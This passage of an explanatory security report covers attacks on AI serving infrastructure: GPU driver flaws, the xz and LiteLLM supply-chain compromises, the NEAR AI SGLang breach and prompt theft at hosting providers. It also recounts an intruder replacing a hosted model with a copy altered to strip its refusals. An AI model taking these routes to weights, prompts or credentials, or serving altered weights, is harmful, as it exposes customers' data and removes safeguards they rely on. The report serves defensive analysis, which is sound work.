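The driver sits below the toolkit, and part of it runs inside the Linux kernel. A program with access to the GPU can send requests to that part at any time, so code in a running container can reach a flaw there. The toolkit does most of its work as a container starts. An intruder who breaks into a running engine has usually missed that moment and does not control the image, so a driver flaw is likely to be more useful to them.

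NVIDIA fixes driver flaws in batches. Its May 2026 update fixed 14, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8 for severity and could let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. A much less serious driver flaw, in the feature that splits a GPU into partitions, could only disrupt service, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24197*. NVIDIA published five more high-severity driver flaws on 30 September. Earlier that month, Paganini (2026) reported in *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day* that someone had published exploit code for an NVIDIA flaw that had no fix.

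Isolation between virtual machines can still depend on NVIDIA's software. When several virtual machines share a GPU, NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager divides it between them. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes a flaw in that manager, CVE-2025-33220, that might let a hostile virtual machine take over the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart. An operator who gives each virtual machine whole GPUs does not need the manager.

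### The break-in at NHN Cloud

NHN Cloud, a large South Korean provider, announced on 6 December 2026 that attackers had exploited NVIDIA driver flaws to get into containers at its Gwangju site. The site is the country's National AI Data Center and serves about 200 institutions and companies, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). NHN Cloud dated the first attempt to 29 November. It later found malware on some hypervisors, and some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had exchanged traffic with outside addresses. The company had not confirmed any leak of personal data by 8 December.

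NHN Cloud has not named the flaws or the driver versions. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) points out that the company also has not explained how the intruders got from a container to the hypervisors. Headlines that attribute the whole route to the driver therefore claim more than the company has. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that NHN Cloud also disabled part of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges it believed had leaked, so the intruders may have used stolen credentials to reach the hypervisors. The case is good evidence that attackers use driver flaws, but much weaker evidence that a driver flaw alone is enough to compromise a hypervisor.

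### Shared machines and dedicated ones

The toolkit flaws are most dangerous on machines where a cloud company runs containers for several customers. Any customer can supply a hostile image, which could take over the host and expose the other customers' data and models. Wiz says it had already used similar escapes to reach customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that host AI models and other software.

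Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier between customers, such as virtual machines. Virtual machines can fail too. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, October 2026) described a Linux flaw that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in live systems at Vercel, a web hosting company. Running code on the host worked only in laboratory tests. Still, an attacker in a container inside a virtual machine has to escape both to reach the host. If the customer rents the whole virtual machine, the toolkit runs inside it, and a toolkit flaw exposes only that customer's own files.

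On machines dedicated to one developer, no other customer can launch the attack, so an attacker has to get an image into the developer's own systems. Wiz suggests that they might trick an employee into running one or tamper with the store the company gets its images from. Checking image signatures helps much more than keeping the machine off the internet, which prevents neither. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23359* rates the flaw as important but not critical, partly because operators rarely allow an attacker's unsigned image to run.

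Escaping the container may gain an attacker little on a dedicated machine. If the hostile image contains the inference engine, the attacker can already read the weights without leaving the container. An escape matters when the operator also runs something less trusted on the same machine, such as a researcher's experiment or an API server without access to the weight files. It would also let an intruder collect the host's credentials and switch off monitoring. For a developer protecting its weights, the toolkit flaws mainly undermine the measures described earlier that keep other programs from reading the weight files.

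Operators of isolated machines also have to decide whether to update at all. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone responsible for GPU servers at a financial company asked whether the May driver fix was mandatory. The servers had no outside connection, and an attacker could exploit the flaw only from the machine itself. Postponing the update is defensible if the operator trusts everything that runs on the machine. But operators often isolate machines in case an intruder does get in, and the driver may then be the next barrier.

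### Dependence on one vendor

A developer that distrusts vLLM or SGLang can write its own engine. It can also avoid the Container Toolkit, which is open source, by setting up GPU access itself or running the engine without containers. But any program that uses an NVIDIA GPU in the ordinary way sends its work through NVIDIA's driver, and almost all AI software also uses CUDA. The developer of a private engine therefore still shares these layers with other NVIDIA customers, including its competitors.

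Outsiders can inspect some of this software. NVIDIA has published the source code of the driver's Linux kernel modules since 2022 and has recommended them for servers since 2024, according to Quarkslab, a French security company. Quarkslab found two bugs in them that a program without special permissions could use to read and change the kernel's memory. The libraries that call these modules are still proprietary, as are most of CUDA and the firmware that runs on the GPU. Researchers can study closed software by working backwards from the finished program, but this takes much longer. A well-resourced state has the time to do this, and unlike Quarkslab it has no reason to publish what it finds.

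Customers waiting for NVIDIA to repair the closed parts may also struggle to get advice. The person who wrote to the forum had no NVIDIA support contract, and Dell, which had supplied the servers, had referred them to NVIDIA. Updating is also disruptive, because an operator has to stop all GPU work on a machine to replace its driver. For a company with tens of thousands of GPUs, that means weeks of moving work around or a noticeable loss of capacity.

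Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-established alternative. Google designs these chips, runs its own models on them and rents them to other companies. A server that uses them needs neither CUDA nor NVIDIA's driver, so none of the flaws described here affects it. Its operator depends instead on Google, whose closed library, libtpu, controls the chips. Amazon's Trainium chips likewise come with Amazon's own software.

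Outsiders can inspect more of AMD's software than NVIDIA's. AMD's Linux driver is part of the public kernel, and most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is open source, although AMD's firmware is not. This openness did not prevent the pickle flaw in AMD's AITER library. Changing chips also means replacing or rewriting the fast GPU routines an engine relies on, which is a large job even for a developer with its own engine.

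It is hard to tell whether any of these chips has safer software than NVIDIA's. Security researchers have published far more about NVIDIA, whose GPUs they can buy and take apart, than about TPUs, which Google has mostly rented out through its own cloud. A short list of known TPU flaws would therefore be weak evidence that few exist.

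## Malicious code in two shared packages, xz and LiteLLM

The flaws described so far began as mistakes, but an attacker can also plant a weakness in shared code. Users then receive it through the same updates that normally deliver fixes. This happened in early 2024 to xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems, and twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, the gateway to AI models whose accidental flaws had also attracted intruders.

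### How the xz backdoor got in

One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained xz for most of the project's life. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small fixes to its mailing list. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) divides what followed into stages. From early 2022 Collin came under sustained pressure, including complaints from other accounts that work was going too slowly and the project needed another maintainer. Between mid-2022 and early 2023 Jia Tan rose from credited author to co-maintainer, with the right to change the code directly. In January 2024 Jia Tan also took control of the project's website.

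Most of Jia Tan's work was useful. The same paper counts more than 500 patches across several GitHub projects. According to *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), only eight commits (recorded changes to the code) were malicious, the first of them on 22 January 2024. By then Jia Tan had been publishing official releases since December 2022, and a reviewer who checked this history would have found a reliable contributor.

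A second account, under the name Hans Jansen, had contributed a feature in June 2023 that the backdoor later used. It is unclear whether Jansen was part of the attack. *Wolves in the Repository* describes what appears to be the same account as new, barely active and silent after the backdoor was discovered, but says the contribution may have been genuine.

Version 5.6.0 of xz, released on 24 February 2024, contained the backdoor. It targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, and could let the attacker run commands with full permissions. OpenSSH does not use xz, but Debian and several other Linux distributors modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, the software that starts Linux services, and systemd's library uses xz. Administrators therefore had xz's code inside their login service even though OpenSSH's developers had not chosen it, much as vLLM's users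 had FFmpeg.

### Half a second

Andres Freund (2024) made the backdoor public on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Freund is a software engineer and wrote in the post that security research was not their field. On machines running Debian's development version, they had noticed that logins used too much processor time and that a tool that checks programs for memory errors was reporting problems in xz. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8 with the new library. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then found that the code came from xz itself.

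After users reported the memory errors in early March, Jia Tan nearly fixed them by changing the malicious files. Jia Tan released the changes in version 5.6.1 on 9 March and presented them as ordinary repairs. Freund cited the public discussion of those repairs as a reason to think that the account's owner was involved and had not simply been hacked.

Freund warned Debian's security team first, so Debian had returned to an older version the day before the announcement. Red Hat confirmed on 29 March that Fedora, the Linux distribution it sponsors, had shipped the backdoor. Few other systems had it, because the malicious code went only into Debian-style and RPM packages for 64-bit Intel and AMD machines, and distributors had mostly put the new versions in pre-release systems.

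The potential reach was far larger. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz. However, a machine was at risk only if it ran a modified OpenSSH and the attacker could reach it. Red Hat assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2024-3094, and *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) lists its severity score as 10.0, the maximum.

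Model servers usually run on the kind of machine the backdoor was built for. If the backdoored versions had reached stable Linux releases, an attacker who could connect to a server's login service could have read the weight files regardless of file permissions.

### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly established who used the name, whether it was one person or several, or whom they worked for. The other accounts that pressed Collin may have belonged to the same people, to impatient users, or to both. There is no public record of anyone using the backdoor to enter a real system.

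Many security researchers suspected that a state was responsible, mainly because the attacker had prepared for two years. This is a reasonable guess, and later analysis strengthened it a little by showing that the backdoor worked only for someone with a particular secret key. Criminals who wanted quick money would have had less reason to prepare for so long or to keep the backdoor to themselves. But a company that sells access to governments, or an unusually patient criminal group, could have done the same.

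### LiteLLM in March 2026

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. They stole the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish its releases, rather than writing patches or befriending a maintainer.

The theft began with Trivy, an open-source tool that searches software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's release process automatically fetched and ran the latest version of Trivy, which attackers had already compromised. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of the process shared one environment, where the publishing credentials were stored as long-lived secrets. The compromised scanner could therefore read credentials it didn't need. The attackers used them to upload packages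 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's GitHub repository.

FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, suggests in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the attackers may have had more than upload rights. During the attack, the owner's account closed the public GitHub discussion and hundreds of bots filled it with comments, which FutureSearch took as a sign that the attackers controlled the maintainer's accounts. LiteLLM later replaced its maintainers' credentials but reported no malicious change to its main source code.

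LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes as the time the malicious versions were available, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI removed the packages, and its timeline shows that the first report arrived only after 1 hour and 19 minutes. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times while they were available. Like Starlette's download count, this figure probably includes many automated installations.

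The malicious code searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and Kubernetes access tokens, and sent them to the attackers. It did not look for model weights, but weights are often kept in cloud storage, and a thief with a stolen cloud credential that can read that storage could download them without accessing the inference engine.

As with xz, the attackers' own mistake exposed the attack. Trend Micro, a security company, reports in *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* that a bug made the code keep starting copies of itself until a machine crashed. The company thinks nobody would have noticed the code otherwise, but researchers regularly scan PyPI for malware and would probably have found it, though perhaps later.

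### Which AI companies reported harm

Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, is the clearest case. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a breach and described itself as one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Mercor did not answer questions about that claim, and it was not clear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data.

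Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The concern was that Mercor's files might reveal how its customers train their models. Reports that thieves had taken such material remained unconfirmed when Nolan wrote. None of the three companies has reported losing model weights through LiteLLM. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI and Anthropic as Mercor's customers.

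CloudSEK, another security company, later listed more than 2,500 organisations whose credentials the attack may have exposed. They include Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, which supply hardware and computing to much of the AI industry. CloudSEK warned that appearing on the list was not proof of a break-in, SecurityWeek reported.

Researchers attribute the March attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group. Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign through Trivy, the JavaScript package site npm and the security company Checkmarx before it reached LiteLLM. The attackers used credentials stolen at each step to carry out the next. In August, Australian police charged two men over their alleged roles in the group (Vicens, 2026, *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*). *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes the group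 as extorting its victims for profit.

### A second malicious release

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It separated the steps, began signing its container images and moved to short-lived publishing credentials. On 21 October 2026 attackers used the rebuilt process to publish another malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that LiteLLM staff accidentally made public on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and noted that they needed to cancel the key, but never cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub credential belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The attacker used that credential to collect the credentials of two engineers.

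The attacker first tried to change the release system through the normal approval process, but failed because the rules on who could approve were strict. The attacker then used the owner's credential to switch those rules off. Publishing a release normally also required approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that requirement the same week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' credentials. Wang points out that the owner's credential could have removed the requirement anyway.

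The project's own system built the release, so the malicious version reached PyPI and the official container images, which the March attack had missed. LiteLLM froze the PyPI release after about 1 hour and 45 minutes and removed the images an hour later. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could access. This fits a known fraud in which criminals run AI services at someone else's expense. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, and nobody had identified the attacker.

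| | xz | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | More than two years | Theft of publishing credentials through Trivy | 11 days after first using the leaked key |
| Route into the release | A trusted maintainer | Direct upload to PyPI | The project's own release system |
| Time from release to discovery | 34 days | 1 hour 19 minutes | About 1 hour 20 minutes |
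| Known reach | Mostly pre-release Linux systems | More than 119,000 downloads | About 49,000 downloads |
| Attacker | Unknown | TeamPCP, according to researchers | Unknown |

The xz attacker had to stay hidden for much longer than LiteLLM's attackers. The xz backdoor was useful only once distributors had put it into stable releases and operators had installed those, which can take months or years. LiteLLM's attackers needed each victim to run the package only once, because it sent credentials off the machine immediately. A crude attack that lasted less than three hours was therefore enough, and it probably reached more machines than the xz backdoor did.

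### Pinning and waiting

Pinning means telling the installer to fetch one exact version of a package instead of the newest. A lock file also records a fingerprint of the package file, so the installer rejects a file that has changed.

In March, pinned packages in LiteLLM's official container image protected its users. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations took the newest version automatically, which is why so many people downloaded the malicious versions so quickly. LiteLLM could also have avoided the attack by pinning Trivy to a version from before Trivy was compromised.

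Pinning would only have delayed exposure to the xz backdoor. An operator who had pinned an older Linux image would have been safe until the next planned update, but would then have pinned the backdoored version. Its fingerprint would have matched, because the malicious file was the official release. Choosing a safe version to return to was also hard. Debian went back to 5.4.5, but Jia Tan was already publishing releases before that version came out.

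PyPI also recommends a waiting period, in which installers ignore any release less than, for example, three days old. That would have stopped all three LiteLLM versions. Stopping xz would have taken a wait of about five weeks, and operators who wait that long for every update also delay fixes for flaws like Starlette's. PyPI therefore advises combining the waiting period with a tool that lets security fixes through. Waiting also depends on other people installing releases early and examining them closely. Freund, for example, found the xz backdoor while running Debian's development version.

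### What a signature proves

A user who checks a signed release learns that the holder of the signing key approved the file, but not that the file is safe.

Signing packages only in LiteLLM's release system would have helped in March, because the attackers bypassed that system and their package would have had no signature. PyPI offers a similar record of which system published a package, but users have to look at it. In October the malicious package would have passed a signature check, because the attacker controlled the system that did the signing.

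A signature check would have passed for xz too. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund on the same mailing list, noted that the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key and advised against trusting even its older files. The signature correctly showed that one of the project's real maintainers had approved the release.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code gets exactly the same finished package. Outsiders can then rebuild a release and compare the result with the published package. A difference suggests that somebody altered the package after the developers wrote the code.

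LiteLLM's March packages would have failed this test, because the malicious code was never in the public repository. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, published by Mozilla.ai, treats this mismatch as the main lesson of the attack. LiteLLM's staff later compared every release back to 1.78.0 with the repository and found that they all matched. Rebuilding from the official repository would probably also have exposed the October release, because the attacker had pointed the release system at a different repository.

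In the xz case, part of the backdoor existed only in the archives that Jia Tan published for distributors. Comparing an archive with the repository would have revealed it, but only to someone who read the differences closely, because archives of older C programs normally contain generated files that the repository lacks. Rebuilding the package from the archive would have produced the same backdoored result every time, so the build would have counted as reproducible.

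The rest of the backdoor was in the repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the compression code. An attacker who put all the malicious code there could pass any comparison between the release and the repository, though someone would be more likely to read it. Volunteers who have worked together for two years are unlikely to review each other's contributions with enough distrust to catch it.

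### A patient state

The evidence does not show that a state carried out any of these attacks, but a state could afford to use the xz method. Jia Tan's 500 patches over two years are roughly a part-time job for one good programmer, so a state could run dozens of such operations at once and accept that most would fail. It is unknown whether any state does this.

The discovered cases are also a poor guide to undiscovered ones. Freund found the malicious code in xz because it was slow, and FutureSearch found the code in LiteLLM because it crashed. A careful attacker who could test the code in a laboratory would remove both symptoms. This doesn't show that other backdoors exist, but three quick or lucky discoveries are only weak evidence that they don't.

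A state that wanted one developer's weights might not need anything as elaborate as the xz backdoor. A contributor could deliberately add another unsafe pickle call to an inference engine, and it would look the same as the honest mistakes other developers have made. If somebody found it, the maintainers would issue a CVE and move on. No advisory suggests that any of the known flaws was deliberate, and there are so many that honest error is the more likely explanation. But a deliberate flaw of this kind would lack the usual signs of a planted backdoor, such as hidden code or a false description.

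Checking who contributors are would help somewhat. Participants in a US government meeting on software supply chains, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), stressed knowing who develops a product and how far to trust them. They noted that users of closed software have to trust the vendor, while users of open-source software have to trust the code and the process that delivers it. A company can at least interview its employees, but the xz project knew Jia Tan only by a name and an email address, which is all most open-source projects know about most of their contributors. However, because xz's code was open, Freund could trace the slowdown to its source within weeks.

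## The NEAR AI breach of November 2026

On 8 November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in the inference engine SGLang to run code on a server belonging to NEAR AI, which runs AI models for customers and markets its service as private. Before then, researchers had found most of the known flaws in inference engines, and there had been little sign of attackers using them. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published the next day, is a rare case of an operator describing a break-in through the engine itself.

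### What the attacker reached

The attacker started on one inference server and moved into other parts of the company's systems, but NEAR AI does not explain how. It cancelled every active session and administrator credential and replaced all its agents' access tokens. It may have feared that the attacker had collected some of them, though many companies would do the same after any break-in.

One of the other systems supported Private Chat, a product that NEAR AI was already phasing out. The attacker downloaded about 100 users' names and email addresses from it, along with some users' plans and balances. The attacker also got into 18 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) on an older deployment and took data including their chat histories, settings and logs. Two customers' API keys, which their programs use to identify themselves to the service, had appeared in logs, and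 NEAR AI cancelled both.

All the user and agent data therefore came from older systems that the attacker reached through the inference server. If that server had been unable to connect to them, the flaw in SGLang might have done the company much less harm.

NEAR AI cannot rule out a more sensitive loss. On 8 November the attacker could have read the requests that the server was processing, including those that customers had sent in confidential mode. NEAR AI does not say how many there were. Reading another program's memory usually leaves no log entry, so the company may never find out whether the attacker did so.

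According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), NEAR AI told users who had not heard from it that they did not need to do anything. It did not say whether it had contacted the people whose requests went through the affected server. The browser maker Brave runs some of its assistant's chats inside NEAR AI's protected environment, and NEAR AI had not said whether the server handled any of them.

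The confirmed figures may also be incomplete. NEAR AI describes them as the findings of its investigation "to date", but says in the same report that it has finished a full forensic review, and a day is very little time for such a review.

### What a trusted execution environment protects

NEAR AI handles confidential requests in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a machine. Anyone who controls a machine can normally read a program's decrypted data from memory, but in this area the hardware blocks that access, even for the host's operating system and administrators. Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU.

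Customers also need to know which software is running inside the protected machine, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how they can check. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code in the machine. Before sending anything, the customer's program compares the attestation with the published fingerprints of the source code. The prompt then travels encrypted, and only the code inside the machine can decrypt it, so a reseller that passes it on cannot read it.

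This would have helped in some of the earlier cases. An attacker who took over a host through a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit would still be outside any protected virtual machine running on it. So would malware on a hypervisor, like the malware NHN Cloud found.

At NEAR AI, SGLang ran inside the protected environment. The engine had to hold the decrypted prompt to compute an answer, so the attacker's code, running in the same place, could also read the prompt. The hardware protection does not distinguish the engine's instructions from an intruder's. NEAR AI wrote in its report that the technology "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside".

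Attestation would not have alerted customers either, because the certificate would have correctly shown that the server was running the published software, which contained the flaw. Certificates also usually describe software as it was at startup, so they may not change when an attacker later injects code into a running program. An attestation, like the signatures on xz and LiteLLM, does not show that the code is safe.

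NEAR AI publishes the code, dependencies and deployment settings of its confidential service so that anyone can check them. An attacker can read the same files and may learn exactly which version of SGLang to study. Publishing them is probably still worth it, because customers cannot compare a certificate with code they cannot see. But it makes falling behind on updates riskier for an operator.

A company that moves a whole serving stack into a protected environment also brings in the stack's flaws, such as pickle links or an old video decoder. In the design Miller describes, a separate program inside the protected machine decrypts and checks each request before passing it to the model server. That may stop some malformed requests, but the model server still has to read the prompt. NEAR AI now says it will examine its inference software, and the services around the protected environment,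 as rigorously as the environment itself.

The problem will soon concern larger companies too. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference of this kind, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already published papers on it.

### Which flaw it was

NEAR AI says that it fixed the flaw on all its inference servers and reported it to the SGLang project. The Hacker News found that, as of 10 November, the company had not given a CVE number, listed the affected versions, or said whether the project had released a fix. No later report appears to have provided this information. Other SGLang operators therefore knew that somebody had a working attack, but could not tell whether their own version was vulnerable.

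NEAR AI reported the flaw to the project, so the maintainers may not have known about it, which would make it a zero-day. This is weak evidence, because the company never uses the term and could have reported the flaw without checking whether the maintainers already knew.

The most obvious published candidate is CVE-2026-111391, which became public on 16 October, about three weeks before the break-in. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) rates it critical and lists SGLang versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 as affected. SGLang evaluated text from outsiders as Python code, which let them run their own code on the server. The mistake is related to loading untrusted pickle data, although pickle was not involved, since in both cases the program executes instructions that arrive as data.

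The range begins with the release that CERT/CC had named as the fix for the March pickle flaws, so operators who updated to fix those flaws got this one. The entry does not show whether the next release, 0.5.23, was safe.

Only the timing and the type of flaw connect CVE-2026-111391 with NEAR AI. The attacker could equally have used one of the SGLang flaws that CERT/CC had published without a patch in May and July. Which flaw the attacker used matters to other operators. If a newer release had already fixed it, updating sooner would have kept the attacker out. If it was a zero-day, NEAR AI could have prevented the damage only by limiting what an intruder on that server could see and reach.

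### The weights on the server

NEAR AI's report does not name the model running on the server. But the server handled confidential requests, and the company says on its website that its protected environments run open models, whose weights anyone can download. The weights were therefore almost certainly already public, and a thief would have had no reason to copy them from NEAR AI.

The breach is good evidence that an attacker can get into the process that serves a model, but it does not show whether an attacker could steal secret weights. Secret weights would probably have been as exposed as the prompts. The attacker would still have had to copy out hundreds of gigabytes, though, which is far more data than the details of 100 users. NEAR AI does not say how it detected the intrusion or whether it would have noticed a transfer of that size.

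Public weights can still be a target if the attacker wants to replace them. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* describes a break-in at another company that hosts models. For a little over two days, an intruder replaced one deployment of a DeepSeek model with an "abliterated" copy, altered to rarely refuse requests. The altered weights were also publicly available.

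Prime Intellect then tested the copy. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model had refused 98 of 100 and the copy refused one. On two similar tests, refusals fell from 304 of 313 to two and from 198 of 240 to none. The copy did as well as the original on tests of scientific knowledge and tool use, so a customer making ordinary requests would hardly have noticed the change. Comparing a fingerprint of the loaded weights with the original's would have revealed the change immediately.

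The intruder made the switch on the day of the NEAR AI break-in. Apart from the dates, there is no known link between the two events, or between Prime Intellect's break-in and SGLang.

### Prompt theft at three hosting companies

Eleven days after the NEAR AI break-in, Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, revealed that attackers had broken into three other companies that host AI models. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos found the breaches by planting secrets in about two million prompts. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake credentials for Amazon's cloud, tied to an empty account. When someone tried to use one of these secrets, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read.

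According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until the researchers told them. The thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with the planted ones. Some of the stolen prompts carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which tells the provider not to store a request after answering it but can't stop a thief from copying the request on arrival.

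The method is convincing because a secret that someone sent only once can hardly leak from anywhere else. But it catches only thieves who try the credentials, so it would have missed a spy who wanted only the content of the prompts. There may therefore have been more than three breaches.

In the largest breach, the thief took every request that the researchers sent during a few short periods in late October, and tested some of the stolen credentials within hours. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived, in front of the inference engine. This is some evidence against a flaw like the one at NEAR AI, because an engine does not normally see requests that the provider has already rejected. However, an intruder could have entered through the engine and then moved to the gateway in front of it.

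One attacker appears to have broken into two of the three companies, since a single rented server used secrets taken from both. A flaw in software that both companies ran would explain this, but so would stolen passwords or a shared supplier. The Hacker News does not report that the attacker got in through a software flaw, so a shared flaw is possible but unproven.

Dragos does not name the three companies, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. NEAR AI is probably not one of them, because its report mentions no warning from outside researchers.

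OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many hosting companies. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced on 22 November that it had dropped three of these companies, but it did not say that they were the three with breaches. It also stopped offering Zero Data Retention on 125 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular host), some of them only as a precaution.

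Miller repeats a claim from social media that one of the dropped companies was Phala, which runs models only in trusted execution environments. OpenRouter links to an incident report from Phala. Miller adds that such hosts carry at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the three dropped companies. With only three companies, that could easily be chance, and companies that promise privacy may also attract more attackers.

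Some of the leaks that Dragos found involved no break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for cheap access to models had, in some cases, recorded the prompts that passed through their systems. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those the researchers had marked as not to be stored. The lab also received prompts that the researchers had sent to American companies reselling its models. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, later said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them automatically. It said it had switched this off on the routes it had identified.

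A trusted execution environment could have thwarted the largest theft. If customers had encrypted their prompts for a protected machine and the thief was copying traffic outside it, the thief could not have read the stolen text, including the planted credentials.

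## Would more varied software help?

NEAR AI's attacker got in through SGLang, which many other companies also run, so the same attack might have worked on them. People often propose that operators run different software, so that a single flaw could not affect them all. Security specialists have argued about this idea since 2003, mostly with Microsoft Windows in mind.

### The case against uniform software

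A monoculture is a farm crop of a single variety, which one disease can wipe out. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a paper by seven security specialists, applied the idea to computers at a time when Windows made up about 94 per cent of the operating systems and similar software sold to US consumers. Its publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft during the US antitrust case, although the association said the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

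Geer and colleagues argued that an attack on computers threatens a whole society in only two situations. In one, the target is unique and indispensable, like the computers that control flights at an airport. Society can identify such targets and concentrate skilled people and money on them. In the other, the attack spreads by itself from machine to machine. Spare machines with the same flaw do not help, so the only protection is to use different kinds of machines. Their examples included Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself across a network) that spread through a flaw Microsoft had patched six months earlier. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

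They also estimated, from the size of its code rather than a count of flaws, that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. This is a criticism of one vendor's quality, and it would apply even if few people used Windows.

Widely used software can be riskier for two reasons, according to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004). Attackers prefer common products, and an infection spreads faster when the next machine it reaches is likely to run the same software. The blog called this added risk the "monoculture penalty". Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) extended the argument from operating systems to the whole internet in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*. They argued that concentration affects how many attackers there are, how exposed their targets are and how much damage follows. They recommended more varied software and suppliers, and insurance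 prices that reflect concentration.

Geer and colleagues' 2003 argument for varied software best fits attacks that spread with little effort. The closest match is the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026, which reached many victims within three hours through automatic updates. The argument fits the theft of a frontier model's weights least well, because those weights are a unique target, and for unique targets Geer and colleagues recommended concentrated protection rather than variety.

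### What variety costs

The first replies to the case for more varied software were about cost. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a pair of short articles, Dave Aucsmith told Geer that companies standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining their systems. He wrote that an airline does not buy as many types of aircraft as it can in case one has a design defect.

Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, later became more sceptical of it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still thought uniform software dangerous, but pointed out that computers with the same software differ in their settings, firewalls and updates. The Storm worm, for example, infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Settings also matter for SGLang, since several of its 2026 flaws exposed only operators who had switched on a particular feature.

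Schneier also argued that two systems are little better than one. South American farmers protect their crops by growing hundreds of varieties of potato, but no company can run hundreds of operating systems. Running two could even make a network less secure, because an attacker can choose the weaker one. An organisation may protect a single system better than two because all its experts can work on it.

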